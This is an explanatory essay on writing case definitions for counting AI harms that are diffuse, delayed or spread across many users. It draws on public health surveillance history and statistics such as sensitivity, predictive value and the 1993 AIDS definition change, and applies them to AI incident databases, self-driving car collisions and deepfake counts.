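# Case definitions for AI harms that are diffuse, delayed or spread across many users

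## What a case definition is and why AI incidents need one

A case definition is a written set of criteria for deciding whether an event or a person belongs in a count. Epidemiologists write one before they count anything, because two people who apply different rules to the same outbreak will arrive at different totals. Counting the harm that AI does raises the same problem. Suppose that a shopping assistant steers each of its million users towards slightly more expensive products, costing each of them a few dollars a year. A regulator who counts faulty systems will record one incident, a regulator who counts harmed people will record a million, and an archivist who counts only reported events will probably record none, though all three could agree on every fact. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes how to count the harm when one model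 spreads it across many people in its list of the field's unanswered questions.

Public health officials have faced such questions for much longer. They use the term surveillance for the continuing collection and analysis of data on harmful events so that someone can act on them. *Tracking the Prevalence of FAS* (Cordero, Floyd and colleagues, 1994) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ties its definition of surveillance to the planning and evaluation of public health practice. A case definition is therefore good or bad for a particular purpose. It has to yield a count that officials can use to tell whether a harm is growing, where it is concentrated, or whether a remedy worked.

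### The parts of a case definition

In 2000, investigators in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, looked into an outbreak of listeriosis, an infection that people usually catch from food. CDC's *Lesson 1*, part of an introductory epidemiology course, reproduces their case definition. A person counted as a case if the illness fitted listeriosis, a laboratory had grown the bacterium from a normally sterile part of the body such as the blood, the person lived in Winston-Salem, and the illness began between October 24, 2000, and January 4, 2001. The national definition had the same medical requirements but no limits on place or date.

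Many definitions also set conditions on exposure, meaning a person's contact with the suspected cause, and state what rules a case out. The disease examples below come from CDC and from *Case Definitions for Public Health Surveillance* (Wharton, Chorba and colleagues, 1990). The right-hand column gives the matching question for an AI incident.

| Part | Disease example | Question for an AI incident |
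|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Infant botulism: a child under one year old | Only users, or also people about whom the system makes decisions? |
| What someone observed | Measles: a rash for three days or more, a fever, and a cough, runny nose or red eyes | Which outcomes count, and who must have recorded them? |
| Exposure | SARS, first definition (2003): close contact with a suspected case, or travel to an affected area, within ten days of onset | What shows that this person's harm involved this system? |
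| Place | Listeriosis outbreak: residence in Winston-Salem | Where the harmed person lives, or where the company operates? |
| Time | Listeriosis outbreak: onset between two dates | The date of the output, or the date of the harm? |
| Exclusions | Kawasaki syndrome: no other more reasonable explanation | Which other causes rule a case out? |

Time and exposure are harder to define for AI harms than for measles, in which the rash has a day of onset. When someone loses savings after taking a chatbot's advice, the case could be dated from the conversation, the investment or the loss, which may fall in three different years. The person may also have taken advice from a relative.

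### Counting cases and diagnosing patients

A health department uses a surveillance definition to produce a number that it can compare with last year's or with another state's, so everyone has to apply the same criteria, even where they give an odd result for an individual. A doctor diagnosing one patient can use any evidence available. Wharton and colleagues describe a teenage boy with swelling in both testicles, a known complication of mumps, during a mumps outbreak at his school. A sensible doctor would diagnose mumps without a laboratory test, but a health department would not count him as a case unless a laboratory isolated the virus. Their Lyme disease definition requires a single skin lesion to reach 5 centimetres, and it carries a warning that it is not appropriate for clinical diagnosis.

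Sometimes the people counting cases never see a patient. *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition* (Kegler, 2005) describes how CDC tracked brain injuries by searching hospital discharge and death records from twelve to fifteen states for a list of diagnosis codes. Some records with a listed code turned out not to be brain injuries, but the method let CDC cover whole populations. Every case definition makes a similar trade-off between sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves out.

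CDC's 1997 revision, *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance*, also advises officials to start containing a disease as soon as they identify a problem, even if they can't yet tell whether the cases meet the definition. The same separation between counting cases and acting on them would suit AI. A company should fix a dangerous product without waiting for anyone to classify the complaints about it, and someone left out of the count may still have a good claim for compensation.

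Evidence often arrives in stages, so many case definitions have tiers. Under the 1990 measles definition, any illness with a rash and fever was a suspected case. It became probable if the patient had the full set of symptoms but no useful laboratory result and no known link to another case. It became confirmed with a positive laboratory test, or with the full symptoms plus a link to another probable or confirmed case. States sent only confirmed measles cases to the national count, but local officials could begin work on suspected ones. CDC notes that when a laboratory result comes back, officials move the patient up to confirmed or reclassify the illness as "not a case".

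### How the United States came to uniform definitions

Massachusetts set up voluntary weekly disease reporting by physicians in 1874. Michigan made reporting compulsory in 1883, and by 1901 every state required notification of selected diseases, according to Chorba, Berkelman and colleagues (1989), in *Mandatory Reporting of Infectious Diseases by Clinicians*. Only states could compel anyone to report, so each kept its own list. Chorba and colleagues found more than 160 infectious diseases and related conditions listed in the states' laws. The states did not agree on a national list until 1951, when their epidemiologists settled on 41 diseases, according to CDC's *Notifiable Disease Surveillance and Notifiable Disease Statistics* (1996).

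States used the same list of disease names but defined the diseases differently. *Utilization of case definitions and laboratory reporting* (Sacks 1985) describes a 1984 survey of the chief epidemiologists of all fifty states, Puerto Rico and Washington, DC. All of them replied, and their case definitions and criteria for counting a case varied substantially. For salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, Chorba and colleagues report that some states counted anyone whose culture tested positive, while others counted only people who also had symptoms. A state that counted every positive culture would have reported more cases than a state that required symptoms, even if both had the same amount of illness.

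The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists approved a uniform set of case definitions in May 1989, and CDC published them in October 1990. Wharton and colleagues explained that, without explicit criteria, health departments and individual doctors had each used their own, which limited the usefulness of the national data. With uniform definitions, officials could compare rates between areas more meaningfully, and states that wanted to exclude more false cases could adopt a stricter rule. Wharton and colleagues asked for "uniformity, simplicity, and brevity" and expected to revise the definitions as tests improved.

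In 1995 the council added the first non-infectious condition to the national list, elevated blood lead levels. In 1996 it added the prevalence of cigarette smoking, which CDC describes as the first risk behaviour on the list. Neither requires anyone to have fallen ill, so both are precedents for surveillance that measures a population's exposures as well as individual cases of illness.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

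Reporting of AI harm is now roughly where American disease reporting was in 1984. Several bodies collect cases under different rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions still differed on whether harm must have occurred.

Here, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. An AI hazard is a circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. For example, if a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and her father sends money, that is an incident. If a bank employee steps in before the transfer, it is a near miss, an example used in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*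 (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A cloning tool that makes such fraud easy, but that nobody has yet used for it, is a hazard. Some definitions of "incident" include near misses, and other industries divide the terms differently. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident" and a fire that burns someone is an "accident".

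Researchers often draw on two public collections of AI incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), an archive of reported AI harms and near harms that began in 2018. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), which gathers incidents and hazards from news reports. The monitor uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires that harm has happened.

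McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls that the founders of AIID chose the word "incident" after rejecting "accidents", which left out intended harm, and "hazards", which was "not event-y". Events are easy to file because they have a date, a place and a victim. But McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe how, two years after the archive's public launch, its editors had a backlog of submissions that did not fit and created a separate category, the "issue", for risks with no such event behind them.

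### Diffuse, delayed and aggregate harm

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly that each affected person may notice little or nothing, as with the shopper's few dollars a year. Delayed harm appears or is recognised long after the exposure that caused it, as when a scan-reading system misses a small tumour and the patient finds out two years later. Aggregate harm is visible only when someone compares many people's outcomes with the expected outcomes. For example, if a hospital's triage tool raises deaths from 10 to 11 per thousand patients, nobody can tell from the patients' charts which death was the extra one.

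These are separate problems, though people tend to confuse them. The tumour patient's injury is grave and affects one identifiable person, so a definition could cover it with a long enough time limit and records that last as long. The extra deaths in the hospital are graver still, but nobody can tell the eleventh patient from the other ten without a comparison group. For the shoppers, someone has to add up losses that none of them would bother to report.

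A single harm can also be diffuse, delayed and spread across many users. Suppose a lender's pricing model sets interest rates 0.05 percentage points too high for borrowers in one district. On a $200,000 mortgage that comes to about $8 a month, which no borrower has reason to notice. The overcharge shows up only when their rates are compared with those of similar borrowers elsewhere, and an auditor may not make that comparison for ten years.

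Existing collections are poorly suited to detecting such a case. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies behind AI systems may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected, who in this case are borrowers who have noticed nothing. If a study eventually exposed a pattern of overcharging without identifying particular events, editors following Atherton and McGregor's rules would file it as an issue and not count it as an incident.

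### Count, rate and exposure

A count is the number of cases. A rate is that number divided by exposure, the number of people, uses or miles in which the harm could have occurred, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong. If a fleet of self-driving cars has 10 crashes in one million miles and then 20 in four million, its count doubles but its rate falls from 10 to 5 crashes per million miles.

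CDC notes that a health official needs counts to plan how many isolation units or vaccine doses to provide. Comparisons need rates. Pennsylvania had over twelve times as many births as Delaware in 2003, but it also had nearly ten times the population. For AI, counts and rates can follow very different trends because use grows so fast. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, estimated that total harm was increasing but use was increasing significantly faster, which suggests less harm per use. A crisis line needs the total to decide how many staff to hire, and a developer needs the rate to tell whether the product has become safer.

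An incident rate is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) had unusually good exposure data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles drifted down. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not worsening safety, explains the volume of incidents. The decline is weak evidence, because a trend at least that steep would appear by chance about 27 times in 100 if the true rate were level. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, they had no equivalent of mileage. They used the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site,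 but this measures interest in the tools better than it measures their use.

Changes in reporting can distort a rate even when its denominator is sound. CDC's hospital-based figures for fetal alcohol syndrome, a birth defect caused by drinking in pregnancy, rose from about 1 case per 10,000 births in 1979 to 5.2 in 1992. Cordero and colleagues thought that doctors had probably become better at recognising and recording the condition, citing a survey in which the share of women who drank while pregnant fell between 1985 and 1988.

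## Missed cases and false cases

A surveillance system can miss people who have suffered a harm and count people who have not. Epidemiologists set out both errors in a two-by-two table. Suppose a chatbot company has one million users, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) have suffered a harm that leaves traces in their conversations. The company runs a detector over all the conversations. It flags 90% of the harmed users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

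| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 (A) | 9,985 (B) | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 (C) | 988,515 (D) | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

In the table, sensitivity is A/(A+C), or 90%, and specificity is D/(B+D), or 99%. Positive predictive value, the share of counted cases that are true cases, is A/(A+B), or about 12%. So despite the detector's high sensitivity and specificity, about seven in eight of the cases it counts are false. CDC uses the same formulas for sensitivity and positive predictive value in its guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems.

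### Why false cases swamp a rare harm

Unharmed users outnumber harmed ones by more than 600 to one, so a 1% error rate among the unharmed produces 9,985 false cases, while a 10% error rate among the harmed produces only 150 missed ones. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would barely help, since only about 13% of flags would then be correct. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut false cases to about 1,000, and about 57% of flags would be correct. At 99.99% specificity, 93% would be correct.

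Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so they can stay the same however common the harm is. Positive predictive value uses both columns, so it depends on how common the harm is. If the harm had affected 15% of users instead of 0.15%, the same detector would have been right about 94% of the people it flagged. This can mislead a company that tests its detector on a sample in which half the conversations are harmful, because about 99% of the flags will be true in the test, compared with 12% in use.

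False cases also waste money and attention. CDC gives the example of hepatitis A. In some states, a public health nurse promptly investigates every reported case and refers the person's contacts for preventive treatment, so a false report wastes the nurse's time. The chatbot company's reviewers would have to read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who had not been harmed.

### Correcting the count

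If p is the true share of people harmed, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share that the detector flags is:

observed = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the true cases caught and the second is the false cases. In the example, 0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985 = 0.011335, or 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true figure. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the equation backwards:

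p = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that is 0.001335 divided by 0.89, which recovers the true 0.15%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. AI researchers now use it because AI models that grade other models' answers make the same two kinds of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out both equations for that purpose. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected figure is too high whenever the true share is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For the chatbot detector that threshold is about 9%, so the uncorrected figure would overstate any harm that affects fewer than one user in eleven.

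When a harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected estimate, because the correction subtracts the rate of false cases from an observed rate that is only slightly larger. In the example, false cases make up 1.00 of the 1.13 percentage points. If the company believed that its specificity was 98.9% instead of 99%, it would estimate about 380 harmed users instead of 1,500. At 99.1% it would estimate about 2,620, and at 98.8% the formula gives a negative number. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the company assumed 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate about 1,690 harmed users.

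Measuring specificity that precisely requires checking many unharmed users. A company that checked its detector by hand against 10,000 of them could only place the number harmed between zero and more than 3,500, using Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty. Checking 100,000 would narrow the range to roughly 750 to 2,250.

Even a precise measurement may not apply to a different group of users. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can stay unbiased when the checked sample differs from the population, but only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the practice of checking a grader once and reusing the result for several models. A mismatch can badly bias the corrected figure, especially when Se + Sp − 1 is small. In the chatbot example, Se + Sp − 1 is high, at 0.89, but the harm is so rare that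 a small mismatch still matters. If the detector's specificity is a tenth of a percentage point lower for teenagers than for the adults on whom the company checked it, the estimate for teenagers will be badly wrong.

Checking only the flags takes less work. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged records, and analysts multiply the total number of flags by the share that the reviewers confirmed. Kegler worked out the statistics of this method for CDC's brain-injury counts, after reviewers in some states found that only about 90% of the records with a listed diagnosis code were true cases. If the chatbot company read 1,000 of its 11,335 flags, it would confirm about 119 and estimate about 1,350 true cases, give or take 230. Analysts have to allow for chance variation in the sample. In one of Kegler's simulations, in which 70% of flags were true and reviewers read a tenth of them, intervals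 that ignored this variation contained the right answer 68% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

Reviewing the flags gives the company no information about the 150 people the detector missed. They are among 988,665 unflagged users, about one in 6,600, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 66,000 users to find ten of them. Kegler left missed cases out of the method for this practical reason. Most surveillance systems provide more information about their false cases than about their missed ones.

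### Birth defects and Lyme disease

Isotretinoin, an acne drug, can cause birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Cordero and colleagues cite an evaluation of case definitions for these defects. The definition with the highest positive predictive value avoided false cases but identified only about 16% of true ones.

A loose definition counts false cases. One sign of fetal alcohol syndrome is poor growth, which doctors commonly define as weight and length below the 10th percentile. About 1,000 in every 10,000 newborns fall below that cutoff, while CDC's programmes estimate that about 2 in 10,000 have the syndrome. A definition based on growth alone would count hundreds of babies without the syndrome for each baby who has it.

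Many true cases also go missing before anyone applies a definition. Between 1980 and 1986, researchers at a large Atlanta hospital examined babies with a systematic checklist for fetal alcohol syndrome. CDC's Atlanta surveillance programme, which relied on what doctors had written in medical records, had picked up only 38% of the cases the researchers found. In a Massachusetts survey, 9% of the paediatricians who had diagnosed the syndrome said they had left a diagnosis out of the record. Records may also miss more cases in some groups than in others. One inner-city hospital reported 88 cases in 98,000 births, while a comparable suburban hospital reported 3 in 72,000. Cordero and colleagues could not tell how much of that difference was real, and suggested that doctors might be less likely to suspect the syndrome in suburban mothers.

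Connecticut's experience with Lyme disease, an infection that ticks carry, shows how much surveillance depends on who reports cases. Ertel, Nelson and Cartter (2012), in *Effect of Surveillance Method on Reported Characteristics of Lyme Disease, Connecticut, 1996–2007*, analysed 79,896 reports that reached the state health department by four routes. Some doctors reported on their own initiative, and a network of volunteers reported every month. In 1996 and 1997, participating laboratories sent doctors a case form with each positive test. The state required laboratories to report positive tests directly from 1998 to 2002, and required two large laboratories to do so again in 2007. Staff then wrote to the doctor for the clinical details they needed to classify the report.

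| Route | Reports | Cases | Not cases | No answer from doctor | Cases as share of resolved reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, own initiative | 19,350 | 12,185 | 4,962 | 2,203 | 71% |
| Doctors, monthly network | 13,040 | 8,666 | 4,316 | 58 | 67% |
| Laboratory forms, 1996–97 | 3,739 | 1,949 | 1,783 | 7 | 52% |
| Mandatory laboratory reports | 43,767 | 10,657 | 15,257 | 17,853 | 41% |

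The 41% for mandatory laboratory reports is uncertain because the doctor never replied for two out of five reports. If none of those patients had Lyme disease, the share of true cases would be 24%, the figure Ertel and colleagues use. If all of them did, it would be 65%.

Laboratories reported more false cases than doctors did, but they also supplied nearly a third of all the true ones. The patients in those true cases tended to be older, and 43% of the patients from the two laboratory routes had late-stage disease such as arthritis, compared with 18% of those whom doctors reported. A state that relied on doctors alone would have recorded fewer false cases, but it would have underestimated the share of patients who were older or had late-stage disease.

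Connecticut used the 1996 national case definition throughout, but its reported cases swung widely. They rose by 49% in 1998, when mandatory laboratory reporting began, and fell by 70% in 2003, after it ended. Reports from doctors also rose in 1998, perhaps because the department's follow-up letters reminded them to report. Ertel and colleagues concluded that these swings were due more to changes in reporting method than to any change in the disease.

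### When a narrow definition is enough

A definition that misses most cases can still show a trend if it misses the same share every year. If cases rise from 1,000 one year to 1,200 the next, a definition that catches 16% will record 160 and then 192, which is the correct 20% rise. Under CDC's guidelines, low sensitivity is acceptable for this purpose as long as it stays reasonably constant. If sensitivity rises from 16% to 20%, the count rises by a quarter even if the number of cases stays the same.

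False cases can hide a trend as well. Suppose harm to the chatbot's users doubles, from 1,500 people to 3,000. The number of flags rises by only 12%, from 11,335 to 12,670, because the roughly 10,000 false cases hardly change. A narrow definition with few false cases may therefore work better than a broad one for tracking a rare harm.

Detecting an outbreak calls for a broader case definition, since a health department that waits for certainty will act late, but a broader definition also produces more false alarms. CDC warns that too many erroneous reports can produce a "pseudo-outbreak", and it noted in a later framework for outbreak detection that investigating false alarms can be expensive. More detailed reports sometimes help more than a broader definition. Minnesota's laboratories identified the molecular subtype of each *E. coli* O157:H7 infection, which let officials recognise outbreaks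 they would otherwise have missed. Recording the model version behind each complaint might do the same for AI, because scattered complaints about one release would be easier to notice.

Measuring the total burden of a harm also requires a broad definition, or at least a good estimate of how many cases a narrow one misses. The US government set a target of no more than 1.2 cases of fetal alcohol syndrome per 10,000 births by 2000. Cordero and colleagues pointed out that a highly selective definition like the one for isotretinoin would be unsuitable for checking whether the target was met, because officials needed to know the actual rate and possibly to track whether affected children received services.

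### Self-driving cars: a news archive and an official record

Finding out what an AI incident archive misses requires a more complete record of the same events. California has one for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues treated these reports as the closest available approximation to the truth and compared them with AIID, which depends largely on news coverage.

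AIID listed 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and the DMV file had 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 were separate Californian collisions, AIID would hold fewer than one in ten of those in the DMV file. The real share is lower, because AIID's list covers other places and includes Teslas with a human supervising. The list also contains some false cases. Of its three incidents with the highest severity rating, one concerned a navigation app during a wildfire and another, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software.

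Abraham and colleagues then checked whether the two records at least rose and fell together, and found that they barely did. The correlation between the monthly totals was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Slow reporting does not explain this. When they shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, and none was statistically significant.

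They also sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assigned phases based on how far the month's count was above or below average and whether the recent trend was rising. AIID and the DMV data produced the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

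The paper gives the monthly range of collisions in the DMV data as 0 to 22, but elsewhere says that California had at least one every month from January 2019. The phase result depends on the second statement, because the rules put any month without an event into "no evidenced occurrence" and the comparison has no DMV months in that phase. The paper also counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, when there are 74.

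The near-zero kappa partly reflects how sparse AIID is. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that was never assigned to the DMV data, so the two could not have agreed. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. That agreement is still weak, but AIID's signal is slightly more informative than the kappa suggests.

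The clearest failure involves Cruise, a robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the same period, self-driving incidents in AIID rose because the story attracted heavy coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on AIID would not have seen that the danger had fallen. If AIID had captured a constant share of incidents, even a small one, it would have shown the drop.

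A rate per mile corrects for growing use but not for a poor count of incidents. Abraham and colleagues calculated that AIID recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The flat count and slightly falling rate described earlier come from these figures. But the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California, which breaks CDC's rule that numerators and denominators must be comparable. Dividing the collisions recorded by the DMV by those miles would better test whether the cars were getting safer.

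Human readers did better than the statistical models. Abraham and colleagues set aside the Tesla incidents, read the remaining reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023. They argue that panels of experts should make such judgements, with the statistics as one input. The proposal is reasonable, but the exercise demonstrated it more than tested it, because the readers were the researchers themselves and already knew what had happened to Cruise.

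### Deepfakes, with no official record

People who make deepfakes don't have to report them. Abraham and colleagues tried to separate real growth in harm from two other influences on the 296 deepfake incidents that AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. One was the spread of the tools, which they estimated from GitHub bookmarks, halving the weight of old bookmarks every two years. The other was public attention, which they estimated from Google searches for "deepfake".

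The raw count rose sharply in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards earlier, in March 2022, and averaged above its old level over the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues say deepfake harm has become endemic, meaning that it persists at a steady level. The broad pattern of a quiet period followed by a busier one held under several changes to their settings.

The date of the main break and its persistence are less certain. When they reran the analysis with old bookmarks losing value faster, the break fell in February 2022, and a rerun at the original two-year setting put it in September 2021. A finer division of the series also shows the adjusted level back near its long-run average from February to September 2025. Those months had the most incidents, 13.2 a month, but the bookmark figure had grown even faster. It is impossible to tell from these data whether deepfakes had become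 less dangerous per use or people had merely bookmarked more software.

Journalists rarely covered the underground forums where much deepfake abuse took place before 2023, so missed cases probably make the early baseline too low and the later rise too steep. Abraham and colleagues estimated that a large increase in search interest was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. They acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate growth in deepfakes from growth in the number of people looking for them.

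AIID influences the press in turn. In 2026 it published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran a story headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded AIID, took this as a sign of public demand for such declarations and of a responsibility to get them right.

### What news-based records favour

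For a harm to enter a news-based archive, someone has to notice it, connect it to an AI system and interest a journalist, and then a person or a program has to pick up the article. If each of those four steps succeeded half the time, the archive would catch about 6% of cases. The archive is more likely to include a fatal crash, which easily passes every step, than a small overcharge, which usually goes unnoticed.

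Coverage also depends on which companies are involved and who submits the reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches AI incidents to the risks that companies disclose to US investors, warns that incident databases miss whatever the media do not report and contain too many cases about large, English-speaking companies. AIID's count also depends heavily on a few volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of its incidents, most of them about American companies' systems. Daniel Atherton, co-author of AIID's editorial guide, had submitted 23%, so the total could change if he had more or less time to spare.

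OECD AIM collects articles automatically. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there, compared with 1,460 incidents in AIID. Some of the difference comes from false cases, because automatic filters let in articles that combine several stories, explain a general pattern or describe a possible vulnerability. An editor using a definition that requires a discrete event should reject these articles. But an article about a pattern may be the only press coverage a diffuse harm ever gets, and a stricter filter would remove it along with the false cases.

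CDC recommends capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two independent lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. If the lists share few entries, many cases are probably on neither. The technique would underestimate the total for AIID and OECD AIM because both draw on the news. A case that one misses is likely to be missing from the other as well, which would make their overlap misleadingly large.

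These problems combine in records of harm to workers. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both collections in August 2024. OECD AIM listed 600 American incidents affecting workers since January 2023 and marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of its incidents overall. The share was 70% in arts, entertainment and recreation. Ledford suspected that the monitor over-represented entertainment because the Hollywood strikes had put generative AI in the headlines.

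AIID had no category for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents with seven terms such as "hiring" and "unemployment". Ledford read the reports of the 126 incidents this retrieved and judged that 57 (45%) concerned harm to workers. "Scheduling" matched only six of these 57, but it matched no irrelevant incidents. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which 11 were relevant, because many of the others were about payments to consumers. Ledford did not read the incidents that matched none of the terms, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

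Ledford concluded that neither collection could support policy on protecting workers. The number of articles about an event does not depend on how many workers in that industry AI has affected. The Hollywood strikes were unusually easy to report because they involved famous people, dates and picket lines. Scheduling software that costs thousands of shop workers an hour's pay each week would give journalists far less to write about.

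## How a new definition changes the apparent trend

Revising a case definition changes the share of cases it catches, so the count can double or halve overnight even though nobody's risk has changed. Health officials revise definitions because tests improve, treatments change the course of a disease, and old criteria turn out to have missed people. All three reasons applied to AIDS in the United States.

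### AIDS in 1993

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the CD4 cells that coordinate the immune response. Under the 1987 definition, infected adults became AIDS cases when they developed one of 23 listed conditions. From January 1, 1993, CDC also counted any infected adult or adolescent with fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood, or with CD4 cells making up less than 14% of their lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell). It added tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer to the list of conditions.

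Better treatment had made the old list of illnesses a less accurate measure of the epidemic. Castro, Ward and colleagues explained in *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition* that preventive drugs were delaying the listed illnesses in people whose immune systems were already badly damaged. Among gay and bisexual men with AIDS, the share with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the most common serious infection in people with HIV, fell from 62% in 1988 to 46% in 1990. Castro and colleagues estimated that 120,000 to 190,000 Americans had a CD4 count below 200 but no listed illness. Outpatient clinics could also report a CD4 count more easily than a list of diagnoses.

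The three new illnesses brought in people the old list tended to miss. Of the 5,371 people reported with one of them in 1993, 26% were women and 63% were black, compared with 15% and 35% of people who met the older criteria.

Health departments reported 49,016 AIDS cases in 1992 and 103,500 in 1993, a rise of 111%, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. More than half of the 1993 cases, 55,432, qualified only under the new criteria, nine in ten of them on the blood count alone. The other 48,068 met the old criteria, 2% fewer than in 1992.

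CDC had forecast a rise of about 75% and predicted that it would fade, because a new definition at first counts everyone who already has the condition as well as those who have just developed it. Reports peaked at 33,875 in the first quarter of 1993 and fell to 18,957 in the last. Doctors had diagnosed 56% of the 1993 cases in an earlier year, compared with 42% of the 1992 cases. In the first nine months of 1994, health departments reported 63,101 cases, compared with 88,075 in the same months of 1993 and 36,333 in those of 1992. A reader who didn't know about the revision would have concluded from these totals that the epidemic had doubled and then shrunk by more than a quarter.

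The 2% fall under the old criteria is not a reliable guide either, because the new definition changed how people collected data for the old one. Once a doctor had reported a patient because of a blood count, the health department might never learn of a listed illness that the patient also had or later developed. But staff following up those patients sometimes found listed illnesses that they would otherwise have missed.

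CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* estimated what the counts would have been under the old definition. For each person reported on a blood count alone, it estimated when the first listed illness would appear, using a separate study of people with HIV in which the median wait was 19 months. This gave about 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3%. Cases fell by 1% among gay and bisexual men but rose by 8% among people who injected drugs and by 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact. Preliminary corrections for unreported illnesses and early deaths would have raised the two totals by 2% and 3%, putting growth at about 4%. Of the three figures for 1993 (up 111%, down 2% and up 3%), the 3% rise is the best estimate of how fast the epidemic was growing.

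The revision also made people with AIDS appear to live longer. Suppose a man's CD4 count falls below 200 in January 1993, he develops his first listed illness in August 1994, and he dies in August 1995. He lived with AIDS for 12 months under the old definition and 31 months under the new one, although his date of death is the same. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias. Among cases reported in 1993, 88% of the people who qualified only under the new criteria were alive at the time of the report, compared with 66% of people who met the old ones. The median CD4 counts of the two groups were 121 and 44. A researcher who compared survival before and after 1993 could easily have mistaken the effect of the new definition for the effect of a new drug. The remedy is to measure survival from the same point for everyone, such as the first CD4 count below 200.

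A chatbot company could make the same mistake. If it began dating cases of harmful dependence from the first worrying conversation instead of a hospital admission, its users would seem to go much longer before coming to serious harm.

### COVID-19, Lyme disease and hepatitis B

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve and transmission parameters in mainland China*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how much each change raised the share of infections that officials counted. The share rose 7.1-fold from the first version to the second, 2.8-fold from the second to the fourth, and 4.2-fold from the fourth to the fifth. Together, these changes raised it more than 80-fold, enough to make a level outbreak appear to be growing rapidly.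 Tsang and colleagues estimated that if officials had used the fifth version throughout, with enough tests, they would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by February 20 (plausible range 161,000 to 359,000) instead of 55,508. Laboratory capacity was also expanding during those weeks, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from that of the testing.

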